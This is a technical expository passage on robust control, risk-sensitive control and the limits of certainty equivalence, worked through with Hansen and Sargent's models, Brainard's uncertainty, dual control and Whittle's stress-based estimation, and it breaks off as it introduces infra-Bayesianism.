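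According to Giordani and Söderlind, Hansen and Sargent stress that the robust solution is "not certainty equivalent". Hansen and Sargent also say that a form of certainty equivalence survives. These statements are compatible because "certainty equivalence" covers two properties. In Simon and Theil's problem, the planner can use the same formula whatever the forecasts, and the resulting rule doesn't depend on the size of the noise. In the robust version, the planner can still use a common formula, but the rule depends on the size of the noise because c now affects the forecasts.

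The robust version also retains part of the original theorem. Setting all the random draws ε to zero doesn't change the decision rule, provided the opponent can still choose w and c still multiplies it. The draws affect only the constant in the value function. The size of the noise, c, still affects the rule because it determines how far the opponent can move the state for a given penalty.

### The same rule from a dislike of risk

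The first version of this result concerned risk rather than doubt about the model. In *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria and their relation to deterministic differential games*, Jacobson (1973) studied an agent that knows its linear model but minimises the expected exponential of a quadratic cost. Control theorists call this *risk-sensitive control*. He found that the best rule is linear, that it depends on the covariance of the noise, and that a game between two players yields the same rule.

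With discounting, Hansen and Sargent apply the exponential one step at a time. Where an ordinary agent would take the average of tomorrow's cost J, theirs uses

2θ ln E exp(J / 2θ)

If J is equally likely to be 0 or 20, the average is 10, but with θ = 5 this formula gives 14.3 because the exponential gives more weight to the bad outcome. As θ grows, the result falls toward the average.

Let J be Py² plus a constant, where the next state y has a normal distribution with mean m and variance c². The quadratic part can be worked out exactly, because the exponential of a quadratic times a normal density is another bell curve:

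2θ ln E exp(Py² / 2θ) = [θP / (θ − c²P)] m² − θ ln(1 − c²P/θ)

The coefficient on m² is D, the same as in the opponent's maximisation, and the last term doesn't contain the action, so the risk-sensitive agent solves the same Riccati equation and gets the same gain, 0.613 when c = 1 and θ = 5. The expectation is finite only when θ exceeds c²P, so the lower bound on θ is also the same.

The agreement arises because weighting each outcome by the exponential of its cost turns the normal distribution of ε into another normal distribution, whose mean is exactly the shift that the opponent would choose. The new distribution also has a larger variance, 1.45 instead of 1 in the running example, but by Simon and Theil's theorem this doesn't change the action. It does change the expected cost, so Hansen and Sargent's two value functions share P but have different constants.

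Someone watching the robot arm could not tell whether it trusted its model and disliked risk, or distrusted its model and had an ordinary attitude to risk. The difference matters to a designer choosing θ, who would ask how bad a large cost would be in the first case and how wrong the model might be in the second. The exact match between risk aversion and distrust of the model depends on the quadratic cost and normal noise, as does the normally distributed worst case. Peter Whittle extended the theory to agents that cannot observe the state directly.

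### A consumer who doubts an income forecast

Hansen and Sargent's main application is to saving. A consumer receives an uncertain income, can save at a fixed interest rate, and wants to keep consumption close to an ideal level b. The penalty each quarter is (c − b)², where c now stands for consumption. The consumer's *marginal utility*, the value of a little more consumption, is proportional to the shortfall b − c. This is a linear-quadratic problem in which income is exogenous and savings are endogenous.

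The ordinary solution is the permanent-income rule. The consumer adds savings to the expected present value of future income and spends a fixed fraction of any change in the total. Robert Hall studied the case in which the interest rate exactly offsets the consumer's impatience. Marginal utility then follows a random walk, so the best forecast of next quarter's value is this quarter's value.

Hansen and Sargent put in numbers based on American data from after the Second World War. The discount factor is 0.9971 per quarter. Income moves by 5.58 for each unit of noise, and 99.92% of any departure from its average carries over to the next quarter. For a consumer that trusts this model, they calculate

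μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + 4.3825 εₜ₊₁

where μ is the shortfall b − c. Consumption moves by almost four-fifths as much as income because the consumer expects most of each change to last.

They then give the consumer some distrust of the income model, while leaving the discount factor unchanged. If the income model is in fact correct, the shortfall now follows

μₜ₊₁ = 0.9976 μₜ + 8.0473 εₜ₊₁

As long as consumption is below its ideal level, the shortfall tends to shrink and consumption tends to rise. The consumer spends less at first and saves the difference as a precaution against income being worse than the model predicts. Consumption also reacts nearly twice as strongly to news about income. Under the worst-case model, the consumer still expects the shortfall to stay the same, as in Hall's theory, and so doesn't plan for consumption to rise. It tends to rise because income keeps turning out better than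 the consumer's pessimistic forecasts.

Both consumers use the same planning formula, spending the same fraction of changes in expected total wealth. They differ only in how they forecast income.

Greater patience could also explain why the consumer saves more. Hansen and Sargent find that a consumer who trusts the model completely, but has a discount factor of 0.9995 instead of 0.9971, follows the same equation, with the same 0.9976 and 8.0473. The two consumers therefore can't be told apart from records of their income, consumption and savings. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* describes how Hansen, Sargent and Thomas Tallarini used this fact in 1999. They first estimated the ordinary model from American consumption and investment between 1970 and 1996, then listed the combinations of greater distrust and lower patience that would have produced the same behaviour, since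 the two changes cancel out.

Asset prices can separate the two explanations. Patience raises the value of all future payments, whereas distrust changes the relative value of payments in good and bad times, because a distrustful consumer acts as if bad times were more likely. In Hansen and Sargent's mathematics, the patient and the distrustful consumer have the same P but different D(P), and prices of risky assets depend on D(P).

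The *market price of risk* is the largest extra return that investors can expect per unit of risk. According to QuantEcon, a worst-case shift of w standard deviations contributes a factor to asset prices whose standard deviation is √(exp(w²) − 1), or roughly |w| when the shift is small. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation therefore adds about 0.10 to the market price of risk. A doubt too small to test with a few years of data can visibly affect prices, even where it has no distinguishable effect on saving.

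### The forecaster has to know the planner's rule

The planner's half of the calculation is as simple as it was in Simon and Theil's problem, but the forecaster's half is harder. Forecasting the opponent's shifts requires the law of motion for the copy X, which contains the planner's robust rule, and that rule depends on the shifts.

QuantEcon's *Robustness* describes the problem as a game between two players, the planner and an opponent. Each player's best rule depends on the other's, so one way to solve the game is to look for a pair of rules that are best replies to each other. If the planner starts with the ordinary gain of 0.525, the opponent's best reply is a shift of 0.174x. The planner's best reply to that shift, counting the opponent's penalty, is a gain of 0.638. The opponent then replies with 0.118x, and the planner with 0.606. The replies converge to a shift of 0.129x and a gain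 of 0.613. The equations with P and D give the same answer directly, but they use the planner's objective from the start.

A change in the objective therefore changes the forecast, even if the environment and the agent's distrust stay the same. Suppose the penalty on the robot arm's actions doubles, from u² to 2u², while θ stays at 5 and c at 1. Correcting an error now incurs a larger penalty, so the opponent can do more harm with each push, and the worst-case shift rises from 0.129x to 0.231x.

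## What survives outside linear models and quadratic goals

Outside linear-quadratic problems, the robust forecast still depends on the goal, and the planner may also need more than a point forecast. What it needs depends on which premise fails.

### Curved marginal utility

A quadratic objective makes marginal utility linear in consumption, as it was for Hansen and Sargent's consumer. For a more realistic consumer, marginal utility rises faster and faster as consumption falls. With logarithmic utility, for example, the marginal utility of consuming an amount C is 1/C, which rises steeply near zero.

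Suppose that such a consumer earns 10 this year and will earn either 5 or 15 next year, with equal probability. Savings earn no interest, and the consumer is not impatient. With quadratic utility, the consumer would save nothing, because expected income next year is also 10. With logarithmic utility and no saving, marginal utility next year will be either 1/5 or 1/15, which averages 0.133, compared with 0.1 this year. The consumer therefore gains by saving, and the best amount to save is 1.12. Economists call this precautionary saving. Unlike Hansen and Sargent's consumer, this one trusts the income model and reacts only to the spread of possible incomes.

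The forecaster could make up for this by reporting an income of 7.75 instead of 10. A planner that took 7.75 as certain would save 1.12 to even out consumption over the two years. But 7.75 is right only for this consumer with these savings. With an extra 10 in the bank and the same income, the right forecast would be 8.42. The forecaster would first have to solve the planner's problem to find the right figure.

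### An action with an uncertain effect

Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, kept the quadratic goal but made the effect of the action uncertain. Suppose that the robot arm is 10 from its target and that only its next position matters. A command of u moves the arm by bu, where b has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected squared distance from the target is then

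E(10 − bu)² = (10 − u)² + 0.25u²

A plug-in planner replaces b with 1, commands the full 10 and has an expected loss of 25. The expected loss is lowest at u = 10/1.25 = 8, where it is 20. The best command is smaller than the plug-in one because the uncertainty multiplies the action, so a larger command adds more variance. The planner now needs both the mean and the variance of b from the forecaster.

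If the action in the running example has such a multiplier, drawn anew at each step, the best gain falls from 0.525 to 0.470. The opponent in Hansen and Sargent's game raised it to 0.613. Whether an agent should respond to doubt with stronger or weaker action therefore depends on what it doubts. Economists have argued over this at length.

Central bankers took Brainard's result as a reason for caution. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2019), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, credit Alan Blinder's book about his time at the US Federal Reserve with spreading the idea. They also quote Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, saying in 2019 that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps". But later work found many exceptions, as Reinhart (2003) points out in *Making Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World*, and Brainard's own article already contained some,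 according to Dupraz and colleagues.

A correlation can produce such an exception. Suppose a disturbance with a standard deviation of 6 also moves the target, and the motor is strong exactly when the disturbance carries the target further away. The covariance between motor strength and the disturbance is 0.5 × 6 = 3. The best command becomes (10 + 3)/1.25 = 10.4, more than the plug-in planner's 10, because a large command now helps to cancel the disturbance. The forecaster has to supply this covariance as well.

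Caution can also be self-defeating when other people forecast what the planner will do. In Dupraz and colleagues' simplest model, inflation depends partly on the inflation that firms expected. Suppose everyone foresees a shock that would raise inflation by 2 points, and each point added to the interest rate lowers inflation by b points, where b has the same mean and standard deviation as before. A bank that follows Brainard offsets 80% of the inflation it expects. Firms know this and expect inflation of 0.5, which brings the total pressure to 2.5. The bank then raises its rate by 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 points, as much as a plug-in bank would, but inflation still ends at 0.5 instead of zero. This happens because the bank's own rule raises expected inflation, which the bank treats as outside its control.

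### Acting in order to learn

In Brainard's problem the agent decides once, so it cannot use what it learns about b. When an agent decides more than once, its actions can also improve its later forecasts. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum gave the name *dual control* to the problem of choosing actions that both steer a system and reveal how it works.

Suppose the state starts at 1 and follows xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + buₜ, where b is either +1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent knows that its action affects the state but not in which direction. There is no noise, the agent acts twice, and the cost is the sum of the squares of the next two states.

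The average of b is zero, so a plug-in planner concludes that its action has no effect and leaves the state alone. Its loss is 1 in each period, for a total of 2. It also learns nothing about b, so it would repeat the mistake however long the problem lasted. Taking the variance into account, as Brainard's planner does, doesn't help, because the expected square of the next state is 1 + u², which is again smallest when the agent does nothing.

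A planner that thinks ahead tries a small action, say 0.1. The state moves to 1.1 or 0.9, and the agent then knows b and can bring the state to zero. The expected cost is 1.01. Knowing the mean of b, or even its whole current distribution, isn't enough to find this plan, because the planner also has to know how the forecaster's beliefs will change after each possible action.

With noise, the agent needs a larger test to learn as much. If the state also receives a normal disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.5, a test of 0.1 shifts the log odds between the two signs by only 0.08 on average. A test of 0.5 shifts them by 2 on average, a factor of about 7 in the odds, but adds 0.25 to the first period's expected cost. The agent has to weigh that increase against how much a better estimate will reduce expected cost in later periods.

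Control theorists say that an action has a *dual effect* if it changes the accuracy of later estimates. In 1974 Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse studied problems with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and an imperfect sensor. According to *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026), they proved that certainty equivalence holds in these problems if and only if the actions cannot change the expected squared error of the estimates. Any such influence breaks certainty equivalence, even if it arises only because a camera sees more sharply from nearby.

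The "only if" half was too strong. Milan Derpich and Serdar Yüksel found a gap in the proof and a counterexample, in which the actions affect the accuracy of the estimates but the certainty-equivalent rule is still optimal. They replaced the condition with a weaker one that still guarantees certainty equivalence. *Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control* (2014) gives a practical case, in which an encoder compresses the sensor's readings before sending them over a network to the controller. The actions have a dual effect, yet separate estimation and control are optimal if the designer can choose the encoder along with the controller. Under other restrictions on the design, separation is not optimal for the same machine and sensor. A dual effect therefore suggests that the planner may need to experiment but doesn't prove it.

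### Small noise

Even where certainty equivalence fails, ignoring the noise may cost very little. Suppose that the arm will drift to a position of 3 if it does nothing, that an action costs u², and that the penalty on the next position is its fourth power instead of its square. Without noise the best action is −2, which leaves the arm at 1. With noise of size c, the expected cost is

u² + (3 + u)⁴ + 6c²(3 + u)² + 3c⁴

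The best action now depends on c, but a plug-in planner chooses −2 regardless.

| Noise size c | Best action | Extra cost of choosing −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −2.009 | 0.0005 |
| 0.2 | −2.034 | 0.008 |
| 1 | −2.591 | 3.3 |

When the noise doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the error in the action grows about fourfold and the extra cost about sixteenfold. *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty* (Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024) proves that this pattern holds generally for smooth nonlinear systems without constraints, where the error in the action grows with the square of the noise and the extra cost grows with the fourth power of the noise. The cost is flat near the best action, so a small error in the action adds little to it.

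Malinvaud proved this property, first-order certainty equivalence, for smooth economic problems. It helps explain why model-predictive control works so well. Moehle (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control*, describes the standard method as certainty equivalence applied beyond the problems that justify it, usually with excellent results.

The guarantee has limits. At c = 1 in the table, the plug-in planner's expected cost is 14.0, while the best achievable is 10.7. Messerer and colleagues also show by example that the pattern can fail when the state is constrained. If the best noise-free plan puts the gripper right against a wall, for instance, even a little noise will make it hit the wall about half the time. A safe margin has to grow in proportion to c, not c². The result also concerns noise around a correct model, so it doesn't protect an agent whose model has the wrong mean.

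### Other problems with exact certainty equivalence

Certainty equivalence is not unique to quadratic goals. Li and Bertsekas (2025), in *Semilinear Dynamic Programming*, study problems whose cost is linear in the state. In their introductory example the next state is

xₜ₊₁ = Aₜxₜ + f(uₜ) + wₜ

where A and w are random, with distributions that the agent cannot influence. The function f can have any shape, and so can the cost of acting.

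For example, an office has a backlog of 100 jobs, and each job costs 1 per day it waits. Overtime of u hours costs u and clears 4√u jobs. Overnight, the remaining backlog grows or shrinks by a random factor with a mean of 1. The office can work overtime today and tomorrow, and pays for whatever is left the day after. One fewer job tomorrow evening saves 1, so the best overtime tomorrow is 4 hours, which minimises u − 4√u. One fewer job this evening saves 1 tomorrow and another 1 on average the day after, so the best overtime today is 16 hours, which minimises u − 8√u.

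These answers are the same whether the factor is always 1 or is 0.8 and 1.2 with equal probability. The value function is a straight line in the backlog, so its average is its value at the average backlog. In Simon and Theil's problem the derivative of the value function was linear, and here the function itself is. (The backlog must be large enough not to run out, or the line would have a kink at zero.)

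The main results of Li and Bertsekas concern problems with no final period, in which neither states nor costs can be negative. In these problems, certainty equivalence can hold even when the action's effect is random. Brainard's planner had to act cautiously because its cost squared a quantity that had been multiplied by a random number, which made the expected cost depend on that number's variance. This does not happen when the cost is linear. If the random factors persist over time and the agent can see their current value, an ordinary forecast of the state is no longer enough, but solving a larger problem without randomness still gives the best rule.

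Linear costs exclude many goals, however. The robot arm's cost rises on both sides of its target, so it cannot be linear. These results add new problems to the list but do not cover the ones that Simon and Theil's theorem leaves out.

Al Ahdab and Leth (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control on Positive Cones*, found a robust counterpart for problems of this kind. They show that if the noise enters the dynamics and costs linearly, the exponential criterion of risk-sensitive control leads to the same rule as a game against an opponent who chooses the disturbances but is penalized for them.

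A linear value function also simplifies the forecaster's work. Suppose the value function is λx and, as in the running example, the opponent's penalty for a shift of w is θw². The opponent then maximises λcw − θw², and its best shift is λc/(2θ), which doesn't depend on the state. The forecaster can give the planner this shift directly, without the copy of the state that Hansen and Sargent needed. Al Ahdab and Leth rule out normal noise in most of their problems because the states have to stay within a region such as the positive numbers. The penalty is then a different function of the shift. The best shift still doesn't depend on the state as long as the distribution of the noise doesn't, but it does depend on λ, and therefore on the goal.

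Planning against a single bad disturbance can still give an approximation when the dynamics are linear and the costs are convex but not quadratic, a case Moehle considers. Such costs can include limits on the state and action. The planner picks the disturbance that best combines damage with plausibility and plans as if it were certain to occur. This is optimal with quadratic costs and normal noise, but in general it gives only a lower bound on the achievable cost and a reasonable rule of thumb. In a simulated example with a battery that supplies an uncertain load, the method made very bad outcomes less likely and barely worsened the average result.

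### The robust forecast in general

The opponent in the linear-quadratic game could only shift the average of the noise. A more general opponent can change any probability, at a price of θ for each unit of relative entropy. (For the same distrust, θ is twice as large here as in the running example.)

Let the model give outcome i the probability q(i), and let v(i) be the outcome's value to the agent, with higher values being better. The opponent chooses new probabilities p(i) to minimise

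Σ p(i) v(i) + θ Σ p(i) ln [p(i) / q(i)]

subject to the probabilities adding up to one. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one outcome to another must change nothing, so v(i) + θ ln [p(i)/q(i)] has to be the same for every outcome. Solving for p(i) gives

p(i) = q(i) exp(−v(i)/θ) / Σ q(j) exp(−v(j)/θ)

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. This is *exponential tilting*, which multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor that falls as its value rises. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, give the same formula for continuous outcomes, along with the resulting worst-case value, price included:

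−θ ln Σ q(i) exp(−v(i)/θ)

This derivation doesn't require a linear model, a quadratic goal or normal noise. With continuous outcomes, the sum becomes an integral, which has to be finite. If it isn't, the opponent can do unlimited damage, as in the running example when θ was too low.

Suppose again that a cup stays in the gripper with probability 0.9 and slips with probability 0.1. Holding the cup is worth 10 and dropping it is worth 0. With θ = 5, the weights are 0.9 × exp(−2) = 0.122 for holding and 0.1 for slipping, so the robust forecast gives a slip a probability of 0.1/0.222, or about 0.45. The worst-case value is 7.5, compared with an ordinary expected value of 9. This value of θ expresses a lot of distrust in the original forecast. The relative entropy of the robust forecast is 0.41, so if it were true, about seven grasps would shift the odds in its favour by a factor of nearly 20.

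### The same forecaster with the opposite goal

Now suppose the task is to drop the cup into a bin, so that a slip is worth 10 and holding on is worth 0. The model, the evidence and θ stay the same. The weights are 0.9 for holding and 0.1 × exp(−2) = 0.0135 for slipping, so the probability of a slip in the robust forecast is about 0.015.

One agent should therefore plan as if the cup will slip almost half the time, and the other as if it will hardly ever slip. No single altered forecast can serve both. Both could use the ordinary forecast of 0.1, but it includes no caution. So the answer to the third question is that, in general, no one can alter the forecast in the right direction without knowing the planner's goal.

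The forecaster also needs to know how much worse the bad outcome is, because the formula multiplies the odds of that outcome by exp(gap/θ), where the gap is the difference in value between the two outcomes. If holding the cup is worth 1 instead of 10, the robust probability of a slip is 0.12 instead of 0.45. In a longer task, the gap depends on everything the planner could do after the slip.

### When the planner can treat the robust forecast as an ordinary one

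The second question was whether the planner can use the altered forecast as if it were an ordinary one. The planner in the cup example had nothing to choose, but Hansen and Miao note that the value can also depend on an action the agent takes before seeing the outcome. Each action then has its own worst-case forecast, because different outcomes are bad for different actions. A cautious agent can still choose the action with the highest worst-case value, but this requires a different forecast for each action, whereas the separation requires one forecast for all of them.

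Such a forecast exists if the game has a saddle point, so that its value V doesn't depend on who commits first. Let a* be the cautious agent's best action, and let p* be the opponent's best choice when it goes first. By definition, a* yields at least V under every forecast the opponent could choose, counting the penalty, and no action yields more than V under p*. So a* yields exactly V under p*, which is the most any action can yield there. A planner that takes p* as the truth can therefore choose a*, and it can ignore the penalty, which is the same for every action.

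The opponent's side of the game rarely causes trouble, because expected value is linear in the probabilities and relative entropy is convex in them. The planner's side needs a similar property: a blend of two actions must always be at least as good as the average of their values. This holds in the linear-quadratic case because a quadratic cost curves upwards, but it often fails in nonlinear problems. For example, if a robot arm can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the blend of the two routes goes through the obstacle. In a problem with many steps, the Bellman–Isaacs condition requires a saddle point at every state.

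The separation can fail even when the agent has only two actions to choose from. Suppose the agent has two grips, A and B, and two models of the cup. Suppose first that the opponent can choose either model without penalty.

| Grip | Value under the first model | Value under the second model | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Grip A is the cautious choice because it guarantees 1, while B guarantees nothing. A does worst under the first model. But if the forecaster tries to be careful by passing that model to an ordinary planner, the planner will choose B, the riskier grip, because B is worth 4 under that model. If the second model is true, B is worth 0.

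A penalty θ on distortion can restore the separation between forecasting and planning if the distrust is mild. Suppose the agent initially considers the two models equally likely. Grip A is better than grip B as long as the first model has a probability below 5/8. The opponent's best reply to A multiplies the odds of the first model by exp(4/θ), so its probability stays below 5/8 when θ is above about 7.8. With θ = 10, the forecast gives the first model a probability of 0.60, and an ordinary planner correctly chooses A. With θ = 5, the probability is 0.69, and the planner switches to B, even though A still has the higher worst-case value.

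### Randomising between actions

The agent can restore the saddle point by choosing at random between A and B. Against the opponent that incurs no penalty, choosing each with equal probability gives the agent an expected value of (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 under the first model and (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 under the second. If the opponent has to go first, its best forecast gives the first model a probability of 5/8. A is then worth 5/8 × 1 + 3/8 × 5 = 2.5, and B is worth 5/8 × 4 = 2.5. Both orders of play now give 2.5, which is more than the 1 the agent could guarantee with A alone.

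Randomising works because it provides a usable mixture of plans when no single plan in between would work. If a robot can take either of two routes around an obstacle, choosing one at random with equal probability is sensible, but following the average of the two routes is not.

This repair is weaker than the separation in the linear-quadratic case, where the cost had a single lowest point and the forecast therefore determined the action. Here the forecast of 5/8 makes A and B equally good, so an ordinary planner has no reason to randomize between them. It could choose B every time, which guarantees nothing. To prevent this, the forecaster would have to send the mixing probabilities along with the forecast, but choosing those probabilities is the planner's job.

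The agent must also stick to the result of the toss. If the coin selects B and the agent then considers the worst case again, it will see that B could be worth 0 while A is worth at least 1, and it will want to switch. An agent that switches whenever the coin selects B will always use A, so its guarantee is only 1. To keep the guarantee of 2.5, it has to judge the plan as a whole before the toss and not reconsider afterwards.

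## Estimating a hidden state when the model is doubted

In Hansen and Sargent's game, the opponent tampered with the noise, but both players could see the state. An agent with only a noisy sensor must first estimate the state, using the model it distrusts. The separation principle isn't enough to determine what the agent should do, because a Kalman filter computes its estimate without reference to the cost function, while a cautious agent wants protection against the estimation errors that would do the most harm.

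Peter Whittle showed that an agent that doubts its model can still estimate the hidden state first and then plan, though its estimate differs from the one it would use if it trusted the model. His theorem, in *The risk-sensitive certainty equivalence principle* (1986), covers linear dynamics, linear sensors, normal noise and an agent that minimises the expected exponential of a quadratic cost. By Jacobson's equivalence, the same rule applies to an agent playing against an opponent.

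### Past stress and future stress

Hammoud, Jordana and Righetti (2021), in *iRiSC*, set out the argument step by step. Take one complete possible history, with a starting state, every push from the noise and every sensor error. When the noise is normal, the logarithm of the history's probability falls in proportion to the sum of the squared disturbances, each divided by its variance. Whittle defined the *total stress* of the history as its cost plus a multiple of its improbability. For a risk-averse agent the multiple is negative, so in the notation of the running example

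stress = total cost − θ × (sum of squared disturbances, each divided by its variance)

A history therefore has high stress if it is both expensive and plausible.

The expected exponential of the cost is an integral of exp(stress/2θ) over all histories. Because the stress is quadratic, this integral equals the maximum of exp(stress/2θ) times a constant that the agent's actions don't affect. So instead of averaging over histories, the agent can find the history with the highest stress among those that fit its sensor readings, and choose its actions to make that stress as low as possible.

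Whittle then cut the history at the present state xₜ. The *past stress* of xₜ is the highest stress of any past that leads there and fits the readings. The agent computes it forwards, one reading at a time:

Past(xₜ) = max over xₜ₋₁ of [Past(xₜ₋₁) + cost at t−1 − θ × (squared disturbances at t)]

The *future stress* is what the opponent can still inflict from xₜ onwards if the agent responds as well as it can. The agent computes it backwards from the end of the task:

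Future(xₜ) = min over uₜ, max over xₜ₊₁ of [cost at t − θ × (squared disturbance at t+1) + Future(xₜ₊₁)]

Sensor errors do not appear in the future stress, because in the worst case each future reading equals its prediction. The backward calculation is therefore the same as for an agent that sees the state, and it gives the same robust rule. Finally, the agent finds the state with the highest sum of past and future stress and applies that rule as if this state were certain.

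### An estimate that depends on the goal

Suppose the Kalman filter estimates the robot arm's position x as 4, with a variance of 1. The arm makes one movement u, lands at x + u without further noise, and incurs a cost of u² + (x + u)². If the agent knew x, it would choose u = −x/2 and incur a cost of x²/2, which is the future stress. With θ = 5 and no earlier costs, the past stress is −5(x − 4)². The sum of the two stresses is highest where x − 10(x − 4) = 0, at x = 4.44, so the agent moves by −2.22 instead of −2.

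The next table keeps the sensor, the filter and θ the same and changes only the task.

| Task | Future stress | Estimate used | Action | Action from the Kalman estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach 0 | x²/2 | 4.44 | −2.22 | −2 |
| Reach 0, with misses penalized three times as much | 3x²/4 | 4.71 | −3.53 | −3 |
| Reach 10 | (x − 10)²/2 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3 |
| Reach 0, with free movement | 0 | 4 | −4 | −4 |

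The cautious estimate moves away from the target, whichever side the target is on, and it moves further when the penalty for missing is larger. When movement carries no penalty, the estimate doesn't move, because an agent that knew its position could reach the target from anywhere without penalty, so no position is worse than another. The Kalman estimate is 4 in every row. A cautious forecaster therefore needs to know the goal to estimate where the arm is now.

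Jordana, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Stagewise Newton Method for Dynamic Game Control with Imperfect State Observation*, give a general formula that combines the two stresses. When the future stress is Fx², the filter's mean is m and its variance is v, their formula reduces to

estimate = mθ / (θ − vF)

As θ grows, the estimate returns to m and the ordinary separation of estimation from control is restored. If θ is too low, no action limits the worst case, as in the fully observed game. In the first row of the table, θ has to exceed 1, the variance of the estimate. A worse sensor increases this variance, so the agent can't distrust its model as much. If the variance were 6, for example, θ = 5 would be too low.

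### Costs already incurred

The past stress contains past costs, which is odd, because no action can change them. They matter when the agent hasn't observed them.

Suppose the arm starts each day from the same dock, and the agent's estimate of the dock's position is again 4, with a variance of 1. The arm has to reach 0 on Monday and 10 on Tuesday. The costs are the same as before, without discounting, and the agent doesn't find out on Monday where the arm landed.

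| Agent | Monday's estimate | Monday's action | Tuesday's estimate | Tuesday's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | −2 | 4 | 3 |
| Robust, with commitment | 3.75 | −1.88 | 3.75 | 3.13 |
| Robust, without commitment | 4.44 | −2.22 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Whittle's method gives the middle row. The opponent has to choose one dock position for both days. A dock further from 0 increases Monday's loss and reduces Tuesday's, so the two effects partly cancel. On Tuesday, the agent starts from a belief with mean 4.53 and variance 1.25, rather than the filter's mean of 4, because it includes Monday's unobserved loss, which was higher the further the dock lies from 0. Accounting for Tuesday's loss then lowers the estimate to 3.75. Monday's loss still matters because the agent's objective uses the exponential of the total loss, so a further loss weighs more in histories where the agent has already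 lost a lot.

Hansen and Sargent derive the same adjustment in their paper on commitment, where both players choose their plans once, at the start. They make each later agent treat the shifted belief as its approximating model. The agent must then respect its earlier doubts, but its later decisions agree with the plan it would have made at the start.

On Tuesday, the agent in the bottom row leaves Monday's cost out of its calculation and doubts the model afresh, starting from the filter's value of 4. Its estimate of the dock's position falls overnight from 4.44 to 3.33, although it has received no new evidence. By the agent's own exponential criterion on Monday morning, which covers both days, this plan without commitment scores 26.58 (lower is better). That is worse than the committed plan, at 26.25, and also worse than the ordinary plan of an agent that never doubted the model, at 26.33.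 These scores leave out a constant that is the same for all three agents.

### Why Hansen and Sargent also drop commitment

Hansen and Sargent nevertheless prefer to do without commitment in some problems, because of discounting. The version with commitment that they can solve one step at a time discounts future costs but not the penalty on the opponent. For the same penalty, the opponent therefore does less damage by distorting later periods, as if θ were rising over time. With a discount factor of 0.95, a θ of 5 has the effect of a θ of about 10 after 14 steps and about 50 after 45. The agent gradually stops doubting its model, even though it has learned nothing that supports the model.

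The game in the running example avoided this by discounting the penalty at the same rate as the costs, so its gain stayed at 0.613. When part of the state is hidden, however, the step-by-step solution with commitment no longer applies if the penalty is discounted. Hansen and Sargent (2005), in *Recursive robust estimation and control without commitment*, therefore let both players choose again in every period. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule as if the approximating model were true, then looks for the worst case. Its doubts about the model persist, and its decision rule stays the same over time.

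The drawback is the kind of inconsistency shown in the bottom row of the table. Hansen and Sargent trace it to a conflict between planning for the future and estimating the state from past signals. They point out that the conflict concerns only hidden states. The agent's distorted beliefs about future signals are still consistent, and in many economic problems only those beliefs affect decisions. If there is no discounting and costs don't depend on the hidden state, the versions with and without commitment agree entirely.

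Dropping commitment also makes the calculation easier, because the agent needs only one filter. If the opponent could change the law of the hidden state directly, the designer would have to solve a new filtering problem for every alternative model. The agent can also use two penalties, θ₁ for doubts about how the system moves and θ₂ for doubts about its current state.

The running example shows the effect of each. With the noisy sensor, the Kalman estimate was 5.19, with a variance of 0.597. To keep the calculation short, suppose the sensor becomes exact from the next step onwards. The agent's action is then:

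| | Trusts the estimate | Doubts the estimate (θ₂ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the dynamics | −2.7 | −3.3 |
| Doubts the dynamics (θ₁ = 5) | −3.2 | −3.9 |

Here the two doubts have effects in the same direction and of about equal strength. A designer who trusts the motor model but not the camera can set θ₁ very high and keep θ₂ low.

### When costs depend only on what the agent sees

Past costs distort the filter only if they vary with the hidden state. If the agent can see everything its costs depend on, every past that fits the readings has the same cost, so including past costs does not change the filter. Hansen and Sargent show that the ordinary Kalman filter is then still the right summary of the past, even for a committed agent that distrusts the model behind it. The agent must still add its fear of future costs before it acts.

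Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, study a consumer who sees total income but not its persistent and temporary parts. A consumer who trusts the model behaves exactly like one who sees the whole state of a more complicated income process, the one the filter produces. Economists can therefore leave out the filtering and start with the complicated process. This equivalence fails when the consumer distrusts the model, because the consumer also has to worry that the complicated process came from filtering with a wrong model.

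Hansen and colleagues expected this extra worry to raise the return investors demand for bearing risk. When they compared economies with and without hidden income components, keeping the feared models equally hard to detect in each, they found little additional effect. They suspected their measure of detectability didn't properly penalize the more complicated model, and they kept the conjecture.

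### A parallel in infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel worked on a related problem in *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory they began to publish in 2020. The theory concerns agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to be exactly true. Such an agent represents its belief as a set of probability distributions and judges a plan by its lowest expected payoff over the set.

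A version of Daniel Ellsberg's urn shows why such beliefs are hard to update. A robot will receive a cup that is metal with probability 1/3 and otherwise glass or plastic, with unknown probabilities. A sensor then reports whether the cup is plastic. If the cup isn't plastic, the robot must choose between a grip that works only on metal and one that works only on glass, and it earns 1 if the grip works. If the cup is plastic, the robot makes no choice and earns a fixed amount g.

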